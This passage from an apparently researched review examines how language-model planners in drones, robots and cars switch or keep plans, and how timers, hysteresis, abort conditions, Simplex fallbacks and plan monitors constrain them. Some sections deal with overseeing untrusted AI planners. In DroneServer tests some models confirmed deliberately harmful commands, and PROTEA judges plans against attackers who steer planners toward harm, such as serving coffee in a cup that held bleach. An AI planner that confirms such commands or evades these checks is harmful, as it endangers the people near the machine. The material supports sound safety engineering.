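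Suppose a drone is flying at 2 metres a second towards a closed glass door 20 metres away, and its planner checks the plan every two seconds. Ignoring stopping distance, it gets five checks. If each check has an independent 50 percent chance of detecting the door, the drone misses it all five times in only about 3 percent of flights. But if the first miss leaves the planner with a firm belief that the way is clear, the later checks add almost nothing, and the drone fails to detect the door in close to 50 percent of flights. Frequent checks therefore do little to protect a drone whose planner holds on to an early mistake, and belief inertia suggests that real planners can be closer to this case than to the first.

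A separate monitor can help because its errors have different causes from the deliberator's. Milou's sonar, for example, did not depend on what the deliberator expected to find. But a simple monitor detects only the failures engineers designed it to detect. It can detect a closed door, but probably not that the robot has entered the wrong office or that the person it is following has changed direction to avoid it. A language model can recognise many more failures, but less reliably.

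This favours keeping to the plan when the planner starts to prefer a nearly equal route, but dropping it immediately when a dependable sensor detects danger. The right response is less clear when only the language model reports a problem. Its report should probably be enough if it rarely raises false alarms, but if false alarms are common, the machine should gather more evidence before changing course, perhaps while slowing down. Setting a sensible commit window therefore requires measuring how often the planner in question detects real failures in time and how often it reports failures that aren't there. Huang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues worked only with text, where nothing changes until the agent acts, so their results can't supply either figure for a machine in motion.

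## Rules that limit when a plan may be replaced

Bratman and colleagues described a filter that protects a plan and an override that allows it to be reconsidered, but did not specify how a robot's software should implement them. The simplest filter is a timer. Other designs switch only when the new plan is clearly better, favour the last manoeuvre, or check whether the facts the plan relies on are still true.

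### Two timers and an override

BRACE, a controller that Liu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, decides whether each request for a new plan reaches the planner. Periodic triggers send requests at fixed intervals. Failure triggers send them after repeated failed actions or a departure from the expected path, and hazard triggers send them in response to safety signals or conflicts with other robots.

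A trigger leads to a replanning call only if the cooldown and the commit window have both run out:

*u*ₜ = 1[*τ*ₜ ∧ (Δₜ ≥ δ) ∧ (κₜ ≥ ω)]

Here *τ*ₜ is true if there is a trigger at step *t*, and ∧ means "and". Δₜ is the number of steps since BRACE last called the planner, and δ is the cooldown. κₜ is the number of steps since the plan last changed, and ω is the commit window. BRACE calls the planner if *u*ₜ is 1; otherwise, the robot continues with its current plan. When failures persist, an override can relax or bypass both timers and allow the planner a longer prompt.

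Suppose the cooldown is three steps, the commit window is five, and a robot arm adopts a new plan at step 0:

| Step | Trigger | Steps since last call | Steps since last change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Periodic | 2 | 2 | Both timers block the call |
| 4 | Periodic | 4 | 4 | The commit window blocks the call |
| 6 | Periodic | 6 | 6 | The planner looks again and keeps the plan |
| 8 | Periodic | 2 | 8 | The cooldown blocks the call |
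| 9 | Failed grasps | 3 | 9 | The planner changes the plan |
| 11 | More failed grasps | 2 | 2 | Both timers would block the call, but the override lets it through |

The gate blocks calls to the planner as well as changes of plan. This saves time, but the planner doesn't process the scene during the wait, so it can't report a danger that the triggers have missed.

### What waiting does to chance switches

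In the chance model, a planner that picks strategy A with probability 0.9 at each of 20 calls switches about 3.4 times. If it chooses afresh only at every fifth call, it makes four choices, with three chances to switch between them:

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 3 ≈ 0.5 switches

The share of runs without any switch rises from 12 to 66 percent. But the planner still picks B one time in ten, and the machine then follows B for five calls instead of one.

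Choosing at every fifth call amounts to a cooldown. A commit window of the same length works differently, because it starts only when the plan changes. After it ends, the planner chooses again at every call until it switches, and a new window then keeps the new strategy in place even if the switch happened by chance. On average, such a planner stays with A for 14 calls and with B for about five. It makes about two switches in every 20 calls and spends 27 percent of its time on B, compared with 10 percent without the rule. A commit window alone can therefore reduce switching while making the machine follow the worse strategy more of the time.

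### What BRACE achieved

Liu and colleagues built BRACE mainly to deal with slow replies. Because replies slow down as the prompt grows, they combined the timers with a pruning program that removes the parts of the prompt it rates least useful, while keeping the beginning and the most recent text. They then counted how many replanning calls missed a deadline:

| Simulated task | Deadline | Missed without BRACE | Missed with BRACE and pruning |
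|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating a building | 2.5 s | 85.5% | 4.7% |
| Passing a shoe between robots | 0.25 s | 100% | 50.0% |
| Eight agents crossing an intersection | 2.5 s | 100% | 4.7% |

Every run in these tests completed its task, with or without BRACE, so the success rate alone would have hidden the missed deadlines.

In navigation, nearly all the improvement came from pruning. BRACE without pruning still missed 85.3 percent of deadlines, while pruning without BRACE missed 3.6 percent. Keeping only the most recent text eliminated missed deadlines. In the shoe task, by contrast, pruning alone left every call late, while BRACE alone halved the share of late calls and cut the robots' average waiting time from 9.1 to 4.2 seconds.

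The agents at the intersection met more deadlines, but near-misses rose from 24.7 to 29.2 per run. There were no collisions. With ten runs per version, the increase in near-misses may be due to chance.

On a harder version of the shoe task, the methods also differed in success rate. Robots failed every time if they never called the planner during the task, made one plan and kept it, or replanned without BRACE. Robots that used BRACE and pruning succeeded in 80 percent of runs.

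This is the most impressive result in the paper, but it provides little evidence about the effect of the timers. The robots with BRACE made more replanning calls per run than those without it (36.8 compared with 30.4), so they did not succeed by replanning less. They also had pruning, which raised success from 47.6 to 100 percent in another test on the same platform without any change to the timers. Liu and colleagues did not test the timers alone on the harder task.

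A real robot arm also made 25 attempts with each method at each of two tasks. It picked up fruit in 40 percent of attempts with BRACE and pruning and in 24 percent with ordinary replanning. It pushed a T-shaped block into place in 32 and 12 percent of attempts, respectively. Those gains amount to four and five extra successes, which chance could explain. With BRACE and pruning, the arm replanned about twice per attempt instead of 3.4 to 3.8 times, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the timers from that of pruning either.

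### A test of the timers alone

The paper's appendix does separate them, in a simplified simulation where success depends mainly on avoiding constant replanning and escaping deadlocks. All the versions in this table used pruning, and the versions with BRACE reacted to a single step's evidence of a deadlock:

| Version | Cooldown | Commit window | Success | Plan changes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
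| Without BRACE | – | – | 5.0% | 166.1 |
| With BRACE | 0 | 0 | 98.3% | 13.1 |
| With BRACE | 0 | 2 steps | 75.0% | 23.3 |
| With BRACE | 3 steps | 0 | 81.7% | 21.7 |
| With BRACE | 3 steps | 2 steps | 78.3% | 20.7 |

The best version of BRACE had no waiting period, although Liu and colleagues credit the improvement to modest waiting periods. Even with both timers at zero, BRACE calls the planner only when a trigger arrives, whereas the version without BRACE replanned at nearly every step. That difference probably explains most of the improvement.

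The commit window, which is meant to reduce plan changes, increased them. Deadlocks also rose, from none to 14.8 per run, probably because the agent had to keep following a plan that had already led to a deadlock and then needed several more plans to get out. Slow detection was even more harmful. When BRACE gathered evidence of a deadlock over three steps instead of one, its success rate without any timers fell from 98.3 to 25.0 percent.

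The simulation is artificial, and a two-step window might help a machine whose planner keeps switching between two good routes. But this is the only one of these experiments that tests a commit window on its own, and its result is evidence against using one where plans often fail.

### Requiring a clear advantage

Unlike a timer, which blocks improvements of any size, hysteresis blocks only small ones. With a margin of 5 points, the drone choosing between the lawn and the roof keeps its current site until the other scores at least 5 points higher.

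Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, prove that such a margin can also enforce a minimum time between switches. Let η be the lawn's lead over the roof and *h* the margin. Just after a switch to the lawn, η is at least *h*. The drone can't switch back until η has fallen to −*h*, so η has to change by at least 2*h*. If it can't change faster than *M* points a second, the time between switches is at least

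2*h* / *M*

If the margin *h* is 5 points and the lead changes by at most 2 points a second, the drone keeps each choice for at least five seconds. A designer can also choose *h* to give the dwell time that stability requires.

The proof requires the scores to change smoothly and no faster than a known limit. The state of the whole system, including the planner's memory, must stay within a bounded region, and the margin must never shrink to zero. A language model that rates both sites anew at each call breaks the smoothness condition, because the lawn can lead by 6 points in one reply and trail by 7 in the next. The planner can then switch immediately. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the limits in their theory are hard to verify for language models, and they tested the theory on small simulated systems that did not include a language model.

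Even without the guarantee, a margin can filter out most noise. Suppose the lawn is truly better by 1 point, and each reply adds an independent random error to that difference, with a standard deviation of 3 points. A planner that always picks the higher score would switch about nine times in 20 calls. With a 5-point margin, a planner that starts with the lawn would switch about 0.6 times on average. A large change, such as a person walking onto the lawn, can still make the drone switch at the next call.

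Hysteresis therefore suits near-ties better than a commit window does. But it needs scores for both options, and many planners return only a choice. It also can't correct a large error. If the planner mistakes a shadow on the lawn for a hole and cuts the score by 40 points, the drone will switch.

### Favouring the last manoeuvre

Some driving systems make a switch less likely without forbidding it. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, give each of five manoeuvres at a junction, such as braking or turning left, a utility *V* that reflects safety, efficiency and the route. They then adjust the utilities in two ways, which together give

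*V*′ᵢ = *V*ᵢ + γ*D*ᵢ − λ · 1[*i* ≠ previous manoeuvre]

*D*ᵢ measures how closely the present scene resembles a recent one in which the car chose manoeuvre *i*, and γ sets the size of this consistency bonus. The last term penalises any manoeuvre other than the previous one by λ. The software converts the adjusted utilities into probabilities with softmax, the exponential formula that language models use for tokens.

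With the switching penalty λ, the car rarely changes manoeuvre for a small advantage but nearly always does for a large one. If λ is 2 and two manoeuvres are equally good, the car's previous choice gets a probability of 88 percent. If braking becomes 6 points better than continuing, it gets a probability of 98 percent despite the penalty. Both figures leave out the bonus.

Unlike the penalty, the bonus helps least when the car is already switching back and forth between manoeuvres. Scenes a second apart look much alike, so if the car has just alternated between accelerating and braking, both manoeuvres get almost the full bonus and the two bonuses cancel out.

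The language model makes the final choice after receiving the probabilities, a description of the scene and the passenger's wishes, so neither adjustment binds it. Dong and colleagues tested the whole system in a driving simulator, where it turned left across the path of a car driven by a person. At medium and high speeds, conflicts between the two cars were about 35 percent shorter than with a standard car-following model and 10 percent shorter than with a game-theoretic one. The researchers did not remove the bonus or the penalty to see what each contributed, or count how often the system changed manoeuvre.

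*Reason–Imagine–Act* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) relies on the prompt instead. At every step, its driving planner receives a short record of its recent decisions, the actions that followed and the results of safety checks. The record is meant to stop the car from repeatedly starting and reversing a lane change, but the model can ignore it, as it can any note in a prompt.

Sun and colleagues did not test a version without the record or count reversed lane changes, so their results don't show whether the record helps. They did test a version without the world model, a program that predicts the next second of traffic for several variants of the chosen manoeuvre. Over 1,000 simulated trips, the full system reached its destination 51.1 percent of the time, compared with 30.2 percent without the world model, and hard braking fell from 207 to 25 events per route. They credit these gains to the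 predictions.

### Measuring how far the world has moved

A plan can also stay in force until the situation has changed enough to make it doubtful. Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, use this approach for a simulated agent that rescues objects from fires, floods and high winds. A language model lists the objects in the order the agent should fetch them, and the agent works through the list. Meanwhile, the software compares the present scene with the one in which the model made the list:

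staleness = λ_T *S*_T + λ_A *S*_A + λ_O *S*_O + λ_H *S*_H

The four parts measure elapsed time, the agent's own movement, changes to the objects and the spread of the hazard. Each λ weights its part, and changes to valuable objects count for more. When the total reaches 0.6, the agent discards the list and asks for a new one.

The staleness score measures change, whether or not the change affects the plan. Walking to the first object and picking it up both raise the score, even though the plan called for both. A decisive change can also count for too little. If the four weights were equal and added up to 1, a fire that completely changed the hazard map would add only 0.25.

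The simulator kept running while each model generated its reply, so the agent lost time when replies were slow. The full system saved 44 percent of the objects' value on average, compared with 25 percent for the best ordinary language-model agent, which used GPT-3.5. Other changes besides the staleness score contributed to this gain. Training GPT-3.5 on 1,000 examples from GPT-5 raised its result to 35 percent, and the trained model with stored lists reached 40 percent. The full system also had a second model that checked the current action while the agent moved. Zheng and colleagues did not test the lists without the staleness score.

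In one reported fire, an agent that used GPT-5 kept changing its target and lost time going back and forth. The agent with a stored list was steadier and fetched the most valuable objects first, but it passed by other objects nearby. With the second model, it picked up a nearby object before crossing the room.

### Conditions written into the plan

A more precise approach is to store the facts that a plan depends on. In *Steins; Gate Drive* (Qiu and Schotten, 2026), a language model chooses among predicted futures for a car on a motorway. The software stores the choice as a forecast, with an expiry time and a fallback action. The model also writes validity conditions, which must stay true, such as "the gap ahead is at least 12 metres", and abort conditions, which must stay false, such as "the time to collision is below 2 seconds".

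The forecast lapses if any of these happens:

- its time runs out
- a validity condition becomes false
- an abort condition becomes true
- a drift score passes its limit

The car then takes a fallback action within one step and requests a new forecast. Each forecast also has an authority level, but this affects only how much drift the software tolerates. An abort condition ends even a forecast with high authority.

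The drift score rises when the gap ahead or the time to collision is smaller than the model predicted, or when the car is in the wrong lane. Unlike the staleness score, it doesn't rise when conditions are better than predicted, so a larger gap doesn't trigger a review of the plan. This keeps the car steady, though it may miss a chance to go faster.

The conditions can refer only to the gap ahead, the time to collision and the drift score, so a cyclist approaching from the side would have no effect until one of those numbers changed. The language model also sets the thresholds, so it can write an abort condition that triggers too late.

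Qiu and Schotten compared three arrangements on ten simulated runs per model. The figures are the share of steps at which the car switched between actions such as accelerating and braking:

| Model | New choice at every step | Stored forecast, with a model choosing each action | Stored forecast, carried out by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21.5% | 9.0% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 21.0% | 19.5% | 16.5% |
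| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | not reported | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.0% | 39.0% | 24.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0% | 68.0% | completed no runs |

Stored forecasts more than halved switching for GPT-5.4 mini but more than doubled it for Qwen3. Qwen3 switched less when software carried out the forecast, so some of its extra switching probably came from the second call, in which a model decides whether to follow the forecast. A plan with good conditions may not steady a car if a language model reinterprets it at every step. (Llama's zero in the first column is no achievement, since the car averaged 9.5 kilometres an hour.)

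Longer forecasts did not steadily reduce switching. With GPT-5.4 mini, the switching rate rose from 2.5 percent with one-second forecasts to 11.0 percent with four-second forecasts, then fell to 2.5 percent with twelve-second forecasts. The longest forecasts slowed the car from 73 to 50 kilometres an hour.

These tests can't show that the conditions prevent crashes. Qiu and Schotten attribute the car's safety to the conditions because it still had no collisions when they switched off the drift limit. But they never switched off the conditions, and the cars that chose again at every step, without conditions, had no collisions either.

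### When an emergency arrives during the wait

The main objection to any waiting rule is that it may block a necessary change of plan. A car travelling at 10 metres a second covers 50 metres during a five-second commit window, and even Uber's one-second delay in Tempe was too long.

This objection applies to BRACE's formula because the formula makes hazard triggers wait as long as periodic ones. The override responds to repeated failures, which suits a robot arm that keeps missing a cup, but a drone's first failure may be a collision.

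Liu and colleagues checked what happened after the timers suppressed triggers. In all 13 cases where the commit window suppressed a trigger, the robot recovered, but an override soon followed. In the 34 cases where the cooldown suppressed one, the robot recovered in 23 and an override followed in 25. So in those 13 cases, the commit window only delayed the replanning call until an override allowed it.

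Abort conditions can respond before anything has failed, and a designer could add them to BRACE so that a reliable hazard signal bypasses both timers. The robot would still have to wait for the planner to produce a new plan. In one real attempt with BRACE, the arm failed to grasp a banana 173 seconds into the run, and the new plan arrived 13 seconds later. An emergency rule therefore needs an action that is ready to run without the planner, such as the fallback in a stored forecast.

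Sun and colleagues put emergency braking in a separate layer. If a collision ahead is imminent, a fixed rule brakes the car before the world model compares any options. The rule can apply again after the comparison if every option breaks a critical safety limit. With a layer like this, a commit window mostly delays choices that can wait, so it can be longer than would otherwise be safe.

An override that fires too easily brings vacillation back. Take the planner that chooses afresh at every fifth call, and suppose false alarms open the gate at a fraction *f* of the other 16 calls. With *p* = 0.9, the expected number of switches becomes

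0.18 × (3 + 16*f*)

If false alarms trigger the override on one call in ten, the figure rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and if they trigger it on half the calls, it rises to 2.0. If the override fires on every call, the figure is 3.4, the same as with no rule.

A false alarm can also lead to repeated plan changes. If it makes a robot arm change plan halfway through a grasp, the arm may drop the object, which counts as another failure and triggers another change. A single threshold can cause a similar loop. If a car brakes when the gap ahead falls below 12 metres and resumes its plan as soon as the gap exceeds 12, it may alternate between braking and accelerating. The car needs hysteresis too, such as braking below 12 metres and resuming only above 15.

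The effect of a false alarm also depends on what the override makes the machine do. If the override lets the planner pick a new route at once, a false alarm can turn a drone round halfway past a tree. Making the drone slow down or hover while the planner reassesses the route usually limits the delay to a few seconds.

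## Independent safety controllers, plan checks and human supervision

Timers, margins and abort conditions make a planner switch less often, but they don't improve its plans. A drone will still crash if it keeps to a route that runs into a wall. Many designers therefore accept that the planner will sometimes choose badly, and put a separate component between it and the motors to decide what the machine does, whatever the planner proposes.

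A language model may be the most capable part of a robot and still have no authority to move it until a much simpler program has checked the command. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority.

### One bad plan, step by step

*PEACE*, the drone system that plans a whole mission in one call, has several such checks. The model receives the task, the drone's state and the positions of objects the camera has detected. It returns a line of reasoning and a list of tool calls, each with arguments of a fixed type. An executor then runs the calls in order.

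Suppose the drone must stay between 2 and 20 metres above the ground and within 50 metres of its take-off point. (PEACE enforces limits of both kinds, but these numbers are invented.) An operator asks the drone to fly to a bench and land, and the model returns:

`takeoff(30); goto(80, 0, 30); land()`

The plan passes validation, which would have rejected an unknown tool or a missing number before take-off, so the executor starts it. A constraint service, which runs independently of the language model, checks each movement before it reaches the autopilot. The service lowers the take-off height from 30 to 20 metres. The flight to the bench would cross the 50-metre boundary, so the service cancels that call and reports the failure. The executor then asks the model for a new plan, using fresh data about the drone and the scene. PEACE limits how often the executor can do this, so the drone can't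 keep replanning forever.

Cancelling a movement is safer than correcting it, because the drone hovers and the planner receives the reason for the cancellation. After a height correction, the drone continues with the rest of the plan unchanged. If the model had chosen 30 metres to clear a 25-metre building, a correction to 20 metres would send the drone into the wall. The constraint service would not detect this, because it checks only height and distance from the take-off point.

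The researchers tested PEACE on 108 instructions in a simulator, including eight that asked for something unsafe. They reported patterns instead of success rates. Plans were most reliable when the instruction included numbers, such as a position or a height. In multi-step missions, one undetected failure could ruin the rest of the mission. PEACE calls the model again only if a tool fails, so an obstacle that appears in mid-flight leads to a new plan only if it causes such a failure. The planner has few chances to switch back and forth between plans, but it could easily persist with one that no longer suits the situation.

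Ramos Silva and Burke tested similar checks in DroneServer, where they treat the language model as an "untrusted commander". No drone left the permitted area in 110 simulated trials where the task was to fly outside it. The checks took a median of 0.12 milliseconds per command, which is negligible compared with the seconds the model takes to reply. If the drone's position data are missing or out of date, the server refuses take-offs and new routes but still accepts commands to land, hold position or return.

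DroneServer also asks the model to confirm dangerous commands. This worked less well than its fixed limits on height, speed and position, because it leaves the decision to the model. In tests with deliberately harmful instructions, the limits held every time, but some models confirmed the commands. Ramos Silva and Burke wrote the tests themselves and ran them in simulation, so outsiders might still find cases they missed.

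### Letting other software find the path

Fixed limits can reject a bad route, but they can't find a good one. Model predictive control can do that. Many times a second, the software predicts where different sequences of commands would take the machine over the next few seconds. It picks the sequence that minimises a cost such as

Σₖ ( ‖*x*ₖ − target‖² + *w*‖*u*ₖ‖² )

while keeping every predicted position *x*ₖ at least a distance *d* from each obstacle. Here *u*ₖ is the command at step *k*, and *w* sets how much the software economises on effort. The machine carries out only the start of the best sequence before the software calculates again.

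A language model can set the target and the distances to keep from obstacles without choosing the motion. *LLM-Land* (2025) uses this arrangement for drone landings. The language model identifies the obstacles, and a predictive controller plans how to land among them. The model might set a larger distance around a person than around a parked car. Even if it identifies a tree correctly, the drone could still hit the branches if the controller doesn't use that information well.

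*VLM-MPPI* (2026) comes closer to strategy switching. An instruction selects one of three ways to fly past obstacles: keep left, keep right or go over the top. A fast planner then looks for a path that fits the choice and continually updates that path. The choice can change in mid-flight. A real quadrotor flew in all three modes without a collision.

With this design, a badly timed switch from left to right changes only which paths the fast planner prefers. If the drone can no longer pass a tree on the right, the planner can stay on the left or slow down. But the planner can't stop the language model from switching, so the drone might still move back and forth in front of the tree without hitting it.

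### The Simplex architecture

A path planner has to be fast and correct in every situation it meets. The Simplex architecture asks for less, because engineers need to verify only one simple controller and the rule for using it. It has three parts:

- The main controller performs well but comes with no guarantees.
- The fallback controller may be slow or crude, but engineers have established what it can do.
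- The decision module chooses which of them drives the machine.

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) repeat a comparison with a driving instructor's car in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*. The car has a second steering wheel and brakes, and the student can drive as long as the instructor can still prevent an accident.

The decision module therefore has to switch before the danger becomes unavoidable. Engineers first work out the fallback controller's region of attraction, the set of states from which the controller will bring the machine back on course. A state includes position, speed and direction. They then remove any state from which the recovery would break a safety limit, for instance by swinging a robot over a kerb. The remaining states form the safe region, *S*.

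If the drone that switched from left to right too late had braking as its fallback, the planner could keep changing sides until the drone was about 12.5 metres from the obstacle, which is its stopping distance. The decision module would then stop the drone. The switching would waste the approach, but the drone would not crash.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, give the switching rule as follows:

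use the main controller if *x*′ ∈ *S* and *t* ≥ *t*_F + *T*_d; otherwise use the fallback

Here *x*′ is the predicted state one control period ahead if the main controller's command is applied, *t*_F is the time of the last switch to the fallback, and *T*_d is a waiting time.

They applied the rule to a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path on a pavement 2 metres wide. The fallback steers towards a point on the path 1 metre ahead, at no more than 0.5 metres per second. To find its safe region, they simulated 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths. In the accepted region, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. They then made the region 5 centimetres narrower, since the robot can move that far before the next check.

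The main controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Jäger and colleagues also made a deliberately bad version by stopping its training early. These are the results on a track with sharp corners:

| Controller | Farthest from the path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Badly trained network | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Badly trained network with Simplex | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
| Fully trained network | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
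| Fully trained network with Simplex | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Fallback alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |

Simplex kept the robot within the 1-metre limit with both networks, each of which exceeded it when used alone. But the networks gave no advantage on this track, because the fallback alone was about as fast and stayed closer to the path. On a gently curving track, the fully trained network needed little or no intervention and averaged 0.543 metres a second with Simplex, compared with 0.498 for the fallback. A main controller is useful only where the machine can stay in the safe region while using it.

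### A wait before handing back control

Without the waiting time, the decision module could make the robot switch back and forth between controllers. If the network steers the robot out of the safe region, the fallback might take over and bring it only a centimetre back inside. The network would then regain control and steer out again, and the two controllers could alternate many times a second along the edge. This can be unsafe even if the fallback works perfectly on its own, as with the pair of stable controllers whose errors doubled when they alternated.

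Jäger and colleagues set the wait to 12.45 seconds, the longest time the fallback needed to return to the path in their simulations. The robot can travel about 6 metres in that time. They suggest that requiring only an average dwell time would let the network drive more often.

Musau and colleagues used safety checks instead of a timer to decide when a one-tenth-scale racing car should return to its main controller. The car switches back only after the main controller's commands have passed the check for 30 control periods, or 1.5 seconds. This works for a controller that issues a new command every period. A language model that takes 3.5 seconds to reply might not produce a new decision in that time, so one old command could pass all 30 checks. For a slow planner, it would make more sense to count safe replies instead of control periods.

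Both designs switch to the fallback as soon as the check fails and wait only before switching back. The wait therefore doesn't delay the response to an emergency, as a commit window can. It reduces speed but not safety, provided the fallback remains safe for the whole wait.

### What the safe region leaves out

On the track with sharp corners, the badly trained network with Simplex strayed 0.936 metres from the path, more than the maximum of 0.681 metres predicted from simulations. The corners created situations that the random paths did not include. The robot stayed within 1 metre only because the limit left some room for error, so the calculated region was not a true guarantee.

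While the car is driving, Musau and colleagues' software calculates a set of boxes that covers every position the car could reach over a short period, allowing for uncertainty in its speed, steering and surroundings. If a box overlaps a wall, a cone or the predicted path of another car, the fallback takes over. The boxes are larger than necessary, which can cause false alarms. When there is time, the software repeats the calculation with time steps half as long, which makes the boxes fit more closely. But it assumes that other cars keep their speed and direction, and Musau and colleagues stress that the results depend on the accuracy of the underlying model.

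A safe region also can't account for an obstacle that the sensors miss. In Berman and colleagues' tests with a real robot dog, the model Grok 4.1 Fast was searching for a table and sent the robot towards the table's reflection in a glass door. People had to stop the robot. A safety check that used the same camera image might well have treated the glass as open space, so an independent safety controller needs its own sensors as well as its own code.

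Making the region smaller to allow for such errors takes control away from the main controller too early. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to give some of that control back. They calculate regions for several fallback controllers in advance, and the robot combines the ones that suit its current situation. The decision takes 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, so it fits easily into each control period. They tested the design in simulation and on a physical robot.

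The same paper gives a reason for switching between the two controllers instead of mixing their commands. Mixing is smoother, but opposing commands can cancel out, as they do when a robot arm averages two action chunks that pass an obstacle on different sides.

The fallback location may also no longer be safe. A drone told to land in a particular car park during an emergency may find people there. In *Drones that Think on their Feet*, Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) let a vision-language model choose the site. Conventional software first finds flat surfaces, and the model ranks up to five of them. The drone flies to the top-ranked one, where the model checks a close-up image for new hazards before the descent. In a simulated city, drones could choose landing places that nobody had specified in advance.

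This makes the fallback more adaptable but harder to verify, because the language model is part of it. A sensible compromise would be to keep a simpler fallback as well, such as hovering while the model looks for a landing site, if the battery and the fault allow it.

### Safe but off course

Musau and colleagues point out that the decision module can easily be made safe by always using the fallback. The machine may then never finish its task. A machine can also keep moving safely while doing the wrong thing.

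Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested this in a driving simulator. They added faults to the high-level commands, so that a car skipped a checkpoint, entered a restricted area or used up the fuel it needed for the rest of the trip. None of these necessarily causes a collision. They ran each kind of check on 108 faulty missions:

| What the software checks | Missions completed | Faults detected | Fallback actions per mission |
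|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Vehicle safety, with Simplex | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Mission rules, at the present moment | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Vehicle safety and mission rules, predicted ahead | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

Simplex worked as designed but did not help the car complete its mission. The check in the third row detected many faults and intervened constantly but saved no more missions, often because it acted too late for the car to recover. Predicting the consequences of each command before carrying it out did save more missions. A rule-based planner issued the commands, but a language model that keeps changing its route could use up a fuel allowance in much the same way.

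A machine that has been proven safe may therefore still never reach its goal. Behaviour trees are a common way to arrange many small controllers in a hierarchy. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (Sprague and Ögren, 2023) gives conditions under which a robot using one still reaches its goal when control cycles repeatedly between the same controllers. A designer who lets a planner switch freely between tested skills would need a result of this kind to rule out an endless loop.

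### Checking the order of steps

Some plans are dangerous only because of the order of their steps. A check that looks at one command at a time will miss this, but engineers can write rules about sequences in temporal logic, a formal language with symbols for "always", "next" and "until". For the parcel drone, a useful rule is

G( goto → X( ¬descend W inspect ) )

G means "at every step", X means "from the next step on", ¬ means "not" and W means "until, if ever". After every flight to a site, the drone must not descend until it has inspected the ground.

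A monitor for this rule has to store only one fact, which is whether the drone has inspected its present site. Each `goto` resets the answer to "no", and each `inspect` changes it to "yes":

| Command | Inspected this site? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `goto(lawn)` | No | Passes |
| `inspect` | Yes | Passes |
| `goto(roof)` | No | Passes |
| `descend` | No | Blocked |

Here the planner inspected the lawn, switched to the roof and continued with the old plan as if the lawn inspection still applied. Each command was reasonable on its own. A change of strategy often leaves an outdated step like this in the plan, and a simple monitor can catch it every time.

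However, the monitor can only enforce rules that someone has written, and it relies on the software to report correctly that an inspection took place. In *PROTEA*, Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) argue that such rules need expert knowledge and seldom transfer to new settings, so they use a language model to judge plans instead. Their aim was to protect against attackers, who can manipulate language-model planners into producing harmful plans.

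In one example, a household robot pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it. Many harmless steps come in between, so a judge could easily miss the connection. PROTEA first removes objects that are irrelevant to the plan. It then gives the judge each action in order, along with the earlier actions and the current state of each object. If the judge accepts the action, a second call to a model updates the object states, for example to record that the cup contains bleach. That record is part of the judge's input when it checks the step where the robot serves the coffee.

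Altaweel and colleagues built a test set from 750 household plans, into which they inserted 91 kinds of harmful behaviour. They compared PROTEA with a judge that read the whole plan at once:

| Judge | Harmful plans caught, whole plan | Harmful plans caught, PROTEA | Correct alarms, whole plan | Correct alarms, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
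| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

For these three models, checking plans step by step caught no more harmful plans than reading the whole plan at once, and it raised far more false alarms. For example, they flagged walking towards a rubbish bin and turning on a second light. The three weaker judges did substantially better with PROTEA, even when many harmless steps separated the harmful ones. When they read the whole plan at once, Llama 3.3 caught 78.7 percent of harmful plans, Mixtral 53.2 percent and Phi-4 50.7 percent. All six models are now old, so the method's value for current ones is uncertain.

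The false alarms matter for strategy switching because each halt triggers a request for a new plan. A judge that often raises false alarms could therefore make a planner repeatedly change plans it would otherwise have kept. The checks also take time. With two calls per step and two seconds per call, checking a ten-step plan takes 40 seconds. That delay may be acceptable before a robot starts to tidy a kitchen, but not when a drone needs a new route in mid-flight.

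### When the supervisor is a language model

A language model can also correct a VLA's motions while the machine carries them out. In Berman and colleagues' tests, this supervision made the robot worse at familiar tasks, but Claude Mythos Preview helped with new tasks that the VLA could not do alone.

A simple calculation shows how the same supervisor can do harm in one setting and good in the other. Suppose a share *w* of the VLA's proposals are wrong. The supervisor repairs a share *r* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. The share of correct actions then changes by

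*wr* − (1 − *w*)*s*

Suppose the supervisor repairs 40 percent of the VLA's wrong actions (*r*) and spoils 5 percent of its correct ones (*s*). If the VLA is wrong 5 percent of the time, the supervisor repairs 2 percent of all actions but spoils 4.75 percent, so the robot does worse. If the VLA is wrong half the time, the supervisor repairs 20 percent and spoils 2.5 percent. The supervisor breaks even when the VLA is wrong about 11 percent of the time, and a more accurate VLA needs a more selective supervisor.

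Berman and colleagues looked for this selectivity by counting how often each model forwarded the VLA's command unchanged. The older Opus 4 and 4.1 did so at about the same rate whether or not the VLA was competent at the task, so their agreement showed little judgement. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 followed the VLA more than any other model did on familiar tasks, but much less on new ones. They detected that the VLA was failing but usually could not fix the problem. Each model had only 36 trials on the new tasks, so the success rates there are approximate.

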